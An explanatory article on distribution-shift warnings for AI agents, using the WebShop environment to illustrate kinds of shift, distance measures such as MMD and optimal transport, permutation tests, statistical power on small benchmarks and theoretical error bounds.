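# Distribution-shift warnings for AI agents: detecting when test tasks differ from training tasks

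## What agents are trained on and how a test can differ

A distribution-shift warning, or shift warning, alerts people who run AI agents when an agent's tasks differ too much from its training tasks, or when its estimated performance drops too low. The idea comes from statistics and older machine learning, where a model that reads X-rays or detects card fraud can lose accuracy when the patients or the fraudsters change. Agents add a complication because they take many actions in a row, each affecting what they encounter next, whereas a classifier gives one answer per input.

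### An agent in a web shop

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting, observing the result and acting again. Most current agents have a large language model at their core. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simulated shopping site that researchers still use to train such agents. The site holds about 1.18 million products from amazon.com and has four types of page: search, results, item and item detail. The agent types a query on the search page. On the other pages it clicks a button, such as a product, a size or "Buy". It receives each page as plain text. For example, a results page reproduced in *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (2025) lists a USB adapter at $13.80 and a privacy screen protector at $9.98, each under a button with a product code.

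The environment consists of the pages, the permitted actions and the rules that connect them. A task is one instruction to carry out in that environment. Crowd workers wrote 12,087 instructions for WebShop, including one for black-and-blue sneakers that are suitable for rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The task distribution is the collection that tasks come from, together with how often each kind occurs. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the instruction and everything that has happened so far. A trajectory is the record of every observation and action in one attempt, up to the purchase.

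When the agent buys a product, the environment computes a reward between 0 and 1. The reward is the share of the requirements that the product meets, multiplied by a factor that drops if the product is the wrong type. The sneaker request contains two attributes, one option (the colour) and a price limit, so the right shoes in the wrong colour would earn 3/4. Only a reward of exactly 1 counts as success.

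Developers train agents in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they start with a pretrained language model and give it recorded trajectories, usually from people or from a stronger model. At each recorded step, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded action more probable by minimising −log π(a\*|o), where π is the policy, o the observation and a\* the recorded action. Yao and colleagues did this, under the older name of imitation learning, with 1,012 human demonstrations that yielded 1,421 searches and 9,558 clicks, so this training covered only pages that a demonstrator had visited.

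Reinforcement learning needs a score instead of demonstrations. The agent attempts a task, the environment returns a reward, and the procedure makes the actions in high-reward trajectories more probable. A popular version, GRPO, has the agent attempt the same task several times and credits each attempt with its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In 2022, this second stage did little for success in WebShop, which stayed near 29% against about 60% for expert humans, but the average attempt shrank from 9.4 pages to 4.8 and the agent became worse at picking the right options. *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025) reports a much larger gain, from 37% to over 85% for a language model with seven billion parameters, again with shorter attempts. Shorter attempts suit the shop where the agent was trained, but may not suit a different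 one.

### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of training tasks and the distribution of test tasks. The standard terms for it predate language-model agents and were developed for classifiers, where x is the input and y is the correct answer. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) found that researchers were using the same terms for different things, and proposed fixed definitions.

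In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between inputs and answers, P(y|x), stays the same. If training requests mostly concern shoes and test requests mostly concern furniture, the right purchase for any given request does not change. In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, the distribution of answers, P(y), changes while the distribution of inputs that go with each answer, P(x|y), stays the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pandemic. Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. When the share of people who are ill rises from 1% to 10%, the chance that a patient with the symptom has the disease rises from about 8% to 50%. A model that learned the earlier odds would greatly underestimate that chance, even though the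 disease produces the same symptoms as before.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x) while the inputs look the same as before. The same survey gives the example of a patchy pattern in chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. This is the hardest case for a warning system. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that, because the inputs haven't changed, nobody can identify a change purely in P(y|x) without correct answers for the new cases.

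A shift is harmful if it lowers performance, and a visible shift does not always do so. In one toy example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, two clusters of data move inwards from −2 and 2 to −1 and 1, and the best dividing line between the classes stays at zero. In another, only the right-hand cluster moves, from 1.5 to 0.5, and the line the classifier learned is no longer the best one. The size of the movement alone does not determine whether a shift is harmful.

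An agent has no single x, so the vocabulary needs extending. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), who found losses after both methods of training in a setting they call OpenAgent, sort shifts by the part of the interaction that changes. Requests can change, as when a user leaves out the name of the thing wanted or buries the order in irrelevant detail. Tools and actions can change trivially, as when the field for a tool's inputs is renamed from "arguments" to "args", or in substance, as when a tool that multiplied by 0.5 now multiplies by 0.1. Observations can also change. For example, a tool that returned structured data may start returning a Markdown table, or an empty string with no error message.

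The dynamics, the rules by which an action leads to the next state, can also change. If the shop gets a new search engine, the same query brings up a different page, as happened when Yao and colleagues sent their agents to the real amazon.com and ebay.com. Everything can also change at once, as when an agent that learned to search, compare and buy in a shop must now search, compare and book flights. For an agent in a new domain, it is close to normal for P(x) and P(y|x) to both change, though in 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues set this case aside as rare and, at the time, impossible to solve.

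Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, add two more places where a shift can occur, the reward and the mechanism that carries out the policy's chosen actions. With a language-model agent, part of that mechanism is the harness, the software that feeds the model its context, runs its tools and executes its actions, so an update to the harness can cause a shift even if the shop stays the same. They also distinguish shifts between training and deployment from shifts during use. They advise distrusting any blanket claim that an agent is robust, since good performance under one kind of shift does not establish good performance under the others.

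### Why early changes spread

A changed input affects only one of a classifier's answers. An agent's policy, however, takes in the whole history, h_t = (q, a_1, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}), where q is the request, each a is an action and each o is an observation. An odd observation at step 3 is therefore part of the input at step 4 and every later step. If the agent responds with a wrong click, it reaches pages that a correct run would never reach. Lv and colleagues call these shifts cascading.

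A WebShop example illustrates this, although it involved no distribution shift. The request was for white blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches. A human searched, opened an item, went back, simplified the query and earned the full reward in eight actions. The trained agent typed 65 inches for the width, bought the only item it opened and received a reward of 0.2.

Small drops in per-step accuracy add up over many steps. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time completes about 82% of its tasks. If a shift lowers per-step accuracy to 90%, it completes about 35%. This calculation is rough because it ignores that one mistake can cause another and that real agents sometimes repair their mistakes.

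### Levels of test

The easiest test repeats the training tasks. A harder test uses new tasks in the same environment, which is the usual arrangement. Yao and colleagues, for example, randomly split their instructions into 10,587 for training, 1,000 for development and 500 for testing. A random split produces new tasks but no distribution shift, since all of them come from the same pool. Splitting by product category would produce a shift, but Yao and colleagues left that to later work. The hardest test uses a new environment. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) defines this strictly, requiring that the test and training sets have no environments in common. Tests in a training environment are held-in, and tests in any other environment are held-out.

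Researchers draw the line between levels in different places. Liu and colleagues count a move from Amazon to eBay as in-domain and reserve "cross-domain" for moves such as shopping to mathematics. Yao and colleagues treat the move from WebShop to eBay as a domain shift in both products and search engine. Their best-scoring agent succeeded on 28.7% of tasks in WebShop, 25% on Amazon and 21% on eBay. With only 100 instructions per site, the drop on Amazon is small enough to be noise. The drop on eBay may be real, but ordinary people succeeded on only 40% of tasks there, compared with 65% on Amazon, so some of it is probably because eBay is harder to shop on.

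Tests within the same level can also differ in how far they are from training. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained in a simulator where either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies over that range while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in a new way. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 uses values outside the training ranges, so there is less reason to expect the agent to succeed.

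A test can also be too similar to training. An agent that had only memorized the right purchase for each training instruction would score perfectly when tested on the same instructions, then fail on the first new request. Contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in the training data, accidentally inflates scores in the same way, and there is evidence of it in public benchmarks. A warning based on the difference between training and test tasks doesn't detect this problem, because the two sets are nearly identical.

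*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) rules out memorised answers by training search agents in one fictional universe and testing them in a newly generated one. The agents matched their training-universe scores in a new universe of the same size and did slightly worse in one ten times larger. This is weaker evidence about how agents perform in new environments, because they were still doing the same kind of search.

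### Two meanings of failure

"The agent failed to generalise" can mean that it gained less on the test tasks than on the training tasks, or that training left it worse on the test tasks than before. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) report both outcomes in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*. When they trained a seven-billion-parameter model in WebShop, its score there rose from 28.6 to 86.5 out of 100, but its average score across four other environments rose by only 4.75 points. When they trained the same model in BabyAI, a simple grid world, its BabyAI score rose from 67 to 88.8, but its WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

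Each meaning has its own measure. The generalisation gap is the score on tasks like those in training minus the score on the test tasks. Transfer is the change in score on tasks outside training, compared with the model before that training, and it can be negative. In ALFWorld, a household simulator, the WebShop-trained agent scored 24.1, a gap of 62 points. It had scored 26.6 before training, so transfer was only about −2.4, and nearly all of the gap came from improvement on WebShop. Anyone who claims that a warning predicts failure therefore has to specify whether failure means a large gap or negative transfer. The 2021 survey also cautions that an agent that acts at random will tend to have a gap of zero, and that the gap means little if the two sets of tasks have incomparable rewards.

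### The parts of a warning

A shift warning consists of a measure, a threshold and a response. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes one for models that make predictions from tables of data, though these models are not agents. The researchers take a batch of new cases without known answers and briefly retrain the model's final stage to contradict its own predictions on that batch, while keeping it correct on a few familiar cases with known answers. The measure is the model's error on the familiar cases. On normal data the two goals conflict, so the error stays high. On strongly shifted data they barely interfere, so the error is lower. To set the threshold, the researchers run the procedure K times on batches they know to be normal, and the alarm goes off when a new batch's error falls in the lowest fraction α of those results. The operator chooses the response,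 which can be to stop the system, pass the case to a person, or collect some correct answers and check.

Such an alarm can go off when performance is fine (a false alarm) or stay silent while performance falls (a missed failure). False alarms are much easier to control, because doing so takes only normal data. Nguyen and colleagues prove that their alarm goes off on normal batches with probability at most α + 1/(K+1), or 6% for α = 5% and K = 99. The proof requires settings fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover their main benchmark comparison, where they used shifted data to help choose a learning rate. Their guarantee for missed failures applies only under extreme shift, and its condition held on none of the ten benchmarks where they estimated it.

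The 6% false-alarm rate covers only batches with no shift. A purely statistical test can also correctly flag a harmless shift, and the operator then stops a working agent unnecessarily. Some researchers therefore try to include harm in the measure. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) counts a shift as harmful when several models that all do well on the training data disagree more often on the new data. This method doesn't need correct answers for the new cases, but disagreement is only a proxy for harm, since the models can agree and all be wrong.

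A warning can come before the test or during the run. A warning before the test compares the collections of training and test tasks, using the wording of the requests, the list of tools, and perhaps some sample pages. It comes early enough to keep the agent out of the new shop altogether, but without trajectories from that shop, it can miss problems that only appear several clicks in. A warning during the run can use the agent's actual observations and actions, but it leaves less time to act. An alarm raised after the agent clicks "Buy" can help explain a bad purchase but can't prevent it. Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, then 20 checks in one trajectory give an 18% chance of at least one. A stricter threshold lowers that chance but lets more failures through.

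## Measuring the difference between training and test tasks

Measuring the shift between training and test tasks takes five steps. The tester chooses what will represent a task, turns it into features (a list of numbers), computes a distance between the two sets of features, tests whether chance could explain that distance, and sets a threshold for the alarm. The first two steps limit the rest, because the distance can't reflect a difference that the features leave out. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that statistical tests can give different results when the representation changes.

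### What represents a task

Training and test tasks are easiest to compare by their instruction text, which is available before the agent takes a step. The text doesn't describe the site, though, so a request for rainproof sneakers looks identical whether the agent must carry it out in WebShop or on eBay.

The tool list shows which actions an environment permits. A simple way to compare two environments is to divide the number of tools they share by the number of distinct tools across both. For example, a shopping site with "search" and "click" and a travel site with "search", "click" and "pick a date" would score 2/3. This score compares only tool names, so it doesn't change if a tool keeps its name but starts doing something different.

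Observations, such as a sample of pages, show the layout and the range of products, but they also contain any formatting the harness adds. If the training pages reached the model as plain text and the test pages arrive as raw HTML, almost any measure of difference will be high, even if the tasks are the same. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) avoids this problem by collecting every trajectory with one harness, OpenHands, so the training and test sets differ only in the content of the tasks.

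Trajectories hold the most information, but they are long and vary in length, so the tester has to compress them. *Divergent Paths* (2026) passes each action and observation through a text encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding. *AgentProv* (2026), a method for auditing companies that sell access to language models, records only which tool a model selects for each prompt in a fixed set. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's trajectory with 12 to 16 numbers, such as the count of steps of each type and how deeply subtasks are nested. This description deliberately omits the names of objects, so buying a lamp and buying a shoe with the same clicks would get the same numbers.

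An agent's trajectories depend on both the task's requirements and the agent's behavior. To describe the tasks alone, Zhang and colleagues use trajectories from a reference solver, such as a human demonstrator or a scripted bot. Before the test, there may be no trajectories from either the agent or a reference solver in the new environment.

Compressing inputs into features can also hide a shift. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) point out in *Failing Loudly* that when many inputs map to the same features, the inputs can change without changing the features. They considered this unlikely unless an adversary arranges it. That assumption seems less safe for agents, since a different price limit or a missing "not" changes which purchase is correct but may barely change the features.

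### Five measures of difference

**Word-sequence overlap** compares runs of n consecutive words, known as n-grams. If G_n is the set of n-grams in a collection, the overlap is

O_n = |G_n(test) ∩ G_n(train)| / |G_n(test)|,

the share of n-grams in the test tasks that also occur in training. Suppose the only training request is "I need black sneakers under 90 dollars". The test request "I need black shelves under 90 dollars" shares four of its six word pairs, for an overlap of 0.67. "Find black trainers costing less than $90" shares none and scores 0, although it asks for nearly the same purchase. BLEU, a more elaborate n-gram measure from machine translation, has the same weakness. Overlap is still useful for finding copied test tasks, where exact wording is the point.

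**Nearest-neighbour cosine similarity** copes better with paraphrase, because text encoders tend to place texts with similar meanings close together. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each test task t, the tester finds the closest training task,

s(t) = max_i cos(e(t), e(x_i)),

where e is the encoder and the x_i are the training tasks, and then averages s(t) over all the test tasks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, used distances between embeddings to construct a shift on purpose. They grouped 44,785 problems, most of them mathematical, into clusters and trained on the 2,000 closest to the centre of one cluster, which let them choose test problems at increasing distances from training.

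A low average similarity between each test task and its nearest training task means that the test tasks have no close counterparts in training. A high average is harder to interpret, because a test task needs only one close counterpart to score highly. If one training request in a thousand concerns furniture and every test request does, each test request can still have a close neighbour, so the average can be high despite a thousandfold change in frequency. The average also tends to rise as the training set grows, because there are more candidates for the nearest neighbour. An encoder may also place "under 90 dollars" close to "over 90 dollars", which would give requests with opposite requirements a high similarity.

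**Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) does take frequency into account. Its square is

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)],

where X and X′ are random training tasks, Y and Y′ are random test tasks, and E is the average. The kernel k scores how similar two tasks are. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. MMD is therefore large when tasks resemble others from their own collection more than they resemble tasks from the other one. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) gives an equivalent definition: take every function in a class determined by the kernel, compare its mean under P with its mean under Q, and keep the largest difference. With a suitable kernel, including the one above, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

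*AgentProv* uses a kernel that equals 1 if two responses come from the same prompt and select the same tool, and 0 otherwise. For a single prompt, MMD² is then the sum of the squared differences between two samples in how often the model picks each tool. If the model picks three tools 60%, 30% and 10% of the time in one sample and 40%, 50% and 10% in the other, MMD² is 0.2² + 0.2² + 0² = 0.08.

MMD can detect any difference if it has unlimited data. With limited data, a poor choice of σ can hide the difference. Testers often set σ from the median distance between all pairs of points, a rule that *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) describes. MMD can also easily miss a change in one feature among many. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) shifted the age column of a 14-column census table by up to 20 years. MMD with default settings almost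 never raised an alarm, while a test that checks one column at a time caught up to 90% of the shifted days. Singh's list of preparation steps doesn't include rescaling, so columns with much larger numbers may have outweighed age. The same problem could arise when a tester combines step counts with prices.

**Optimal-transport distance** asks how far the training distribution would have to move to become the test distribution. The usual version, Wasserstein-1, is

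W₁(P, Q) = inf_π E_(x,y)∼π ‖x − y‖,

where π is any plan for pairing the mass of P with the mass of Q and inf picks the cheapest. Suppose three training tasks take 4, 5 and 6 clicks, and three test tasks take 6, 8 and 10. The cheapest plan pairs them in order, with moves of 2, 3 and 4, so W₁ is 3 clicks. With one feature, the answer comes in that feature's own units, which MMD doesn't offer.

With several features, someone has to decide how many clicks count as much as one extra level of nesting, and the result depends on that decision. More features also make W₁ larger and noisier. Zhang and colleagues increased the number of features from 12 to 34 on Countdown, a number puzzle that language models solve by search. The distance between two kinds of search rose from 2.97 to 5.65 and the noise roughly doubled, but the additional features did not improve predictions of success.

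**A domain classifier** is a model that predicts whether a task comes from the training or the test collection. The tester labels each task "training" or "test", trains the model on half of the tasks, and checks its accuracy on the other half. If the two collections come from the same distribution, the model can only guess. With equal numbers from each collection, the best possible accuracy is 1/2 + TV/2, where TV (total variation) is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one set of tasks. A true accuracy of 65% therefore implies a TV of at least 0.3. The tester can also rank the test tasks by how confidently the classifier labels them "test", then inspect the highest-ranked ones. The classifier needs enough examples to learn from, and it will use any cue that separates the collections, including a trivial one.

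### From a number to an alarm

Two random halves of WebShop's training instructions would differ a little on each of these measures, so a non-zero distance is not by itself evidence of a shift. For example, *FRAMES-VQA* (2025), which compares sets of questions about images, reports an MMD, multiplied by 10,000, of 20.02 for questions from the training distribution and 23.18 for the most distant set. The floor near 20 probably comes from the formula. The simplest estimate of MMD² also compares each point with itself, which adds 2/1,000 when each set has 1,000 points, or 20 on that scale.

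A two-sample test supplies the missing reference by asking how large the measure would be if both samples came from the same distribution. The most widely applicable version is the permutation test:

1. Compute the measure D on the real training and test tasks.
2. Put all the tasks in one pool, shuffle the labels "training" and "test", and compute D again.
3. Repeat the shuffle B times.
4. Compute p = (1 + the number of shuffles with D at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

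If 12 of 999 random shuffles of the training and test labels give a difference at least as large as the real one, p is 13/1,000, or 0.013. Without a shift, the labels are arbitrary and the real split is equivalent to another shuffle, so an alarm threshold of p ≤ 0.05 produces a false alarm at most 5% of the time. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) uses the same argument to justify setting the critical value of MMD by shuffling. Shuffling works for any measure of difference, including a domain classifier if the tester retrains it after each shuffle.

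Shuffling the labels takes computing time, but formulas that avoid it can be unreliable on text. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, count how many reference points have another reference point as their nearest neighbour in the pooled sample. With 100 points in each sample and no shift, the expected count is 100 × 99/199, or about 50, and a higher count suggests that the samples occupy different regions. They derived a normal approximation to set the threshold, but on real text embeddings it didn't reliably keep false alarms at the intended 5%, while shuffling the labels did.

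The items being shuffled should be independent. Pages from one trajectory resemble each other, so shuffling twenty of them separately treats one unusual trajectory as twenty pieces of evidence. Shuffling whole tasks is safer, but it makes the sample smaller, and a very small sample can make an alarm impossible. With three training tasks and three test tasks, there are only 20 possible relabellings, and swapping the two groups doesn't change the MMD, so p can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.1.

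The threshold for the raw distance between two samples has to change with the sample size, as *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) notes. A fixed threshold can raise false alarms when batches are small. For example, many companies raise an alarm when the population stability index, a measure common in credit scoring, reaches 0.2. The index sorts a feature into bins and adds up (p_b − q_b) ln(p_b/q_b), where p_b and q_b are the two samples' shares in bin b. With ten bins and a batch of 50 cases, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18. Singh simulated 30 days without any shift and got an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, but on only 1.6 days on average with batches of 200.

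A tester can also compare each feature separately, often with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest vertical gap between the feature's cumulative distributions in the training and test data, Z = sup_z |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|. If 70% of training requests have at most 12 words and only 40% of test requests do, the gap at 12 words is 0.3. *You've Changed* (2025) applies the KS test to features of generated text, such as psycholinguistic scores, to check whether someone has altered a language model.

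Testing many features adds false alarms, as repeated checks during a run do. With 20 independent features and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.0025, which keeps that chance at 5% or less whether or not the features are independent. The stricter threshold also misses more shifts. A tester who tries five representations and reports the most striking result has also run five tests and should correct for them.

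Singh says the Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms, but the paper's tables list identical counts with and without it. The uncorrected counts are also strangely low. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level should raise at least one false alarm on about half of the days, but the KS test did so on fewer than one in 30. The fixed-threshold results make statistical sense, but the Bonferroni results need to be replicated.

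### Small benchmarks

Suppose a tester trains a domain classifier to tell WebShop tasks from tasks in a new shop, then applies it to 100 tasks that it hasn't seen, 50 from each. It labels 65 correctly, where guessing would give 50 on average. The exact probability of doing at least this well by guessing is

p = Σ_{j=65}^{100} C(100, j) / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002,

where C(100, j) is the number of ways to get exactly j right. At a threshold of 0.05, the alarm sounds. It would still sound after a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests.

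If there are only 20 tasks, 10 from each shop, and the classifier gets 13 right, the accuracy is again 65%, but p is about 0.13, which is too high to trigger the alarm. The classifier needs 15 correct answers out of 20 (75%) to pass the threshold, compared with 59 out of 100.

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. If the classifier's true accuracy is 65%, the test has a power of about 91% with 100 tasks and about 25% with 20. These figures assume the classifier is equally accurate in both cases. A tester with few tasks usually also has few to train the classifier on, which lowers its true accuracy and reduces the test's power further.

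The absence of an alarm on a small benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the tasks are alike. With 13 correct out of 20, a 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 41% to 85%, which includes both no shift and a very large one. The tester should report that interval along with p, and calculate the test's power before relying on the alarm. To support a claim that two collections are similar, the tester has to start by assuming that they differ by at least some margin, and reject that assumption only if the data contradict it. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* develops such tests for MMD.

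More runs of the same 20 tasks don't help much. They give a better estimate of the agent's score on those tasks, but the collection still contains only 20 instructions.

### The *Failing Loudly* experiments

The standard reference on how these pieces work together predates language-model agents. Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the objects and animals of CIFAR-10. They altered the test images by adding noise, rotating and shifting images, removing examples of one class, or making small adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier. They varied the strength of each change and applied it to 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. For every combination, they ran each detector on 10 to 10,000 test images at a 5% threshold and averaged the results over five random splits.

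The best method reused an ordinary image classifier. Rabanser and colleagues ran both samples through it, collected the probabilities it assigned to each class, and ran one KS test per class with a Bonferroni correction. MMD did best on features from an untrained neural network. The domain classifier performed worst at every sample size where all three methods were tested. The table gives the share of shifts each method detected.

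| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on class probabilities | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| MMD on untrained-network features | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
| Domain classifier | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

These averages depend on the mix of shifts. With 100 images, the KS method detected 82% of the large shifts and 14% of the small ones. Even with 10,000 images, it detected only 54% of the small ones. We can't infer much about agents from the exact percentages, but many agent benchmarks have a few hundred tasks or fewer, and all three methods missed a large share of the shifts with samples that small. For an agent, the closest equivalent of the best-performing method would use the probabilities that the policy assigns to possible actions, which Rabanser and colleagues didn't try.

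Some detected shifts did no damage. COIL-100 contains photographs of 100 objects from all sides. When the training photographs covered angles from 0 to 175 degrees and the test photographs covered the rest, statistical tests found a clear difference, but the classifier's accuracy didn't suffer. The tests also detected a harmless shift in the official MNIST split, which researchers had assumed was random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a KS test on the pixels gave p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of about 6 × 10⁻⁵.

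To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues took the test images that the domain classifier most confidently identified as new, got the correct labels for them, and measured the original classifier's accuracy on them. This needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than the full sample. For an agent, the equivalent would be running it on the few test tasks that look least like training, which is practical in a simulated shop but risky on a live site where the agent uses a real credit card.

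### When only the wording changes

Suppose every WebShop request in the training set begins "I am looking for" and every request in the test set begins "Please find me", with no other difference. A domain classifier can use the first word alone to label all 100 held-out tasks correctly, which gives a p-value of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Yet the change doesn't hurt the performance of an agent that buys the same product under either wording.

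Larger samples make alarms over small differences more likely. If a slight difference in style lets the classifier tell test tasks from training tasks with a true accuracy of 52%, a test on 100 tasks will rarely detect it. With 10,000 tasks, the expected 5,200 correct answers are four standard deviations above chance, which gives a p-value of about 0.00003. A small p-value is evidence that the tasks differ, but it doesn't measure how much they differ or whether the agent will do worse.

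A difference in style alone is easy to detect. Zakharov and colleagues used a general-purpose text encoder to compare paper abstracts written by people with abstracts written by GPT-4, and most of their tests separated the two at moderate sample sizes. A team that asks a language model to rewrite its benchmark could therefore trigger a distribution-shift warning without changing what any task requires.

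The choice of features can make the measurement less sensitive to wording. In *FRAMES-VQA*, a set of reworded questions scored 20.10 on MMD, almost the same as the 20.02 for ordinary questions, while questions that blind people asked about their own photographs scored 23.18. Rewording had little effect on the embeddings, whereas it would have changed n-gram overlap. But wording can matter to an agent, as when a user buries the request in irrelevant detail, and features that ignore wording would miss that too.

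### Comparisons on text and agent tasks

No single test is best for every kind of shift. Zakharov and colleagues compared five tests on artificial data with 250 points per sample. MMD and a classical test of means were best when the average changed. When only the spread changed, their own nearest-neighbour test was best and MMD came second. An optimal-transport measure was much weaker in high dimensions, and an older nearest-neighbour test that treats the two samples symmetrically lost nearly all its power. A tester who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect therefore has a reason to run more than one test and correct for multiple testing.

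The largest recent comparison of real instructions is Seegmiller and Preum's (2026) *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They used WildChat, a collection of a million messages that people sent to OpenAI's models, to form 192 pairs of training and test sets that differed in time, user group or location. They also drew 72 pairs at random to see what each measure would be without a systematic shift. Their most sensitive measure was MAUVE, which sorts embeddings into clusters and compares how much of each set falls into each cluster. A score of 1 means no difference. MAUVE averaged 0.96 for random pairs, 0.61 between user groups, 0.54 between time periods and 0.05 between locations. Language may explain some of the difference between locations, because their example of a prompt from Paris is in French even though they meant to keep only English.

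The other measures changed less. BLEU fell from 0.57 for random pairs to 0.49 between user groups. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the new prompts are for a model trained on the old ones, stayed near its random baseline. Seegmiller and Preum suspect this is because the model's original training included so much text that little was unfamiliar. The result is inconvenient for operators because perplexity is one of the easiest measures to collect from a running model.

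GPT-4o judged answers from models trained on shifted prompts against answers from models trained on matching prompts. The models trained on shifted prompts lost 88% of comparisons when the shift was between user groups and 44% when it was over time, although the shift between user groups was smaller as measured by MAUVE. These models answered single messages and took no actions.

Comparing trajectories can reveal a shift that comparing instructions would miss. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) treats an agent's path through a maze as a string of symbols and measures how much editing would turn one path into another. The experiment made the results of actions increasingly random, with a noise level from 0 to 0.4, while the instruction stayed the same. Measures based on the longest sequence that two paths have in common detected the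 change at every level. Dynamic time warping, which stretches one path to align it with another, found no significant change at 0.1 but became very sensitive at higher levels.

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of agent trajectories, with 52 pairs of groups from household, science, shopping, coding, robot and grid-world tasks. For each pair, they computed W₁ between the two groups and divided it by the distance between two samples from the same group, using the larger of the two groups' distances. They counted a pair as separate if this ratio was at least 3 and stable across repetitions, and 33 of the 52 pairs were. The three pairings of a household simulator, a science simulator and WebShop had ratios between 6.3 and 10.6. In the household simulator, the tasks of heating an object and cooling an object had a ratio of only 1.5 because both follow the same sequence of steps.

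The cut-off of 3 is a convention, and two results from Zhang and colleagues show that it is a poor guide to harm. Human and GPT-4 demonstrations in WebShop had a ratio of 4.1, so changing the demonstrator in the same shop would set off an alarm. Zhang and colleagues also ran one model, Qwen3-8B, on 300 software repairs in two harnesses. It made about 50 calls to read code per task in mini-SWE-agent, which offers a single command-line tool, and about 17 in OpenHands. Success on the 299 usable tasks was 1.7% in mini-SWE-agent and 6.4% in OpenHands. The ratio for the two harnesses was 2.2, so an alarm set at 3 would have missed a move from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent that cut the agent's successes by almost three-quarters.

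## What theory says a measured difference can predict

Theorists have proved several results, mostly for classifiers, that relate the distance between two sets of tasks to the drop in performance from one set to the other. Most of these results are bounds, which limit how large the drop can be but don't give its actual size. The best-known bound includes a term that nobody can compute without correct answers for the test tasks.

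### A ceiling on test error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard bound for classifiers that answer yes or no. In a shop, such a classifier might decide whether the product on a page meets the request. If h is the trained rule, ε_S(h) is its error rate on training cases and ε_T(h) is its error rate on test cases, then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ.

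The distance d compares training inputs with test inputs and does not require correct answers. It depends on H, the class of all rules that the training procedure could have produced. Any two rules in H disagree on some fraction of training cases and some fraction of test cases. The distance is twice the largest gap between these two fractions for any pair of rules, so it lies between 0 and 2. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of training error and test error that any single rule in H achieves.

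Suppose the trained rule is wrong on 5% of training cases. The two rules whose rate of disagreement changes most between training and test disagree on 10% of training cases and 40% of test cases, so d is 2 × 0.30, or 0.6. The best single rule, h\*, is wrong on 1% of training cases and 3% of test cases, so λ, the sum of the two, is 4%. The test error is then at most 5% + 30% + 4% = 39%, where the 30% is half of d.

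The proof compares h with h\*:

1. Since h\* is wrong on 3% of test cases, the test error of h is at most 3% plus the share of test cases on which h and h\* disagree.
2. By the definition of d, that share is at most 30 points higher than the share of training cases on which they disagree.
3. Two rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so h and h\* disagree on at most 5% + 1% of training cases.

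The total is again 39%, but this is an upper bound, and the true test error could be 5% or even zero. An operator who stops every system with an upper bound of 39% will stop some that work perfectly.

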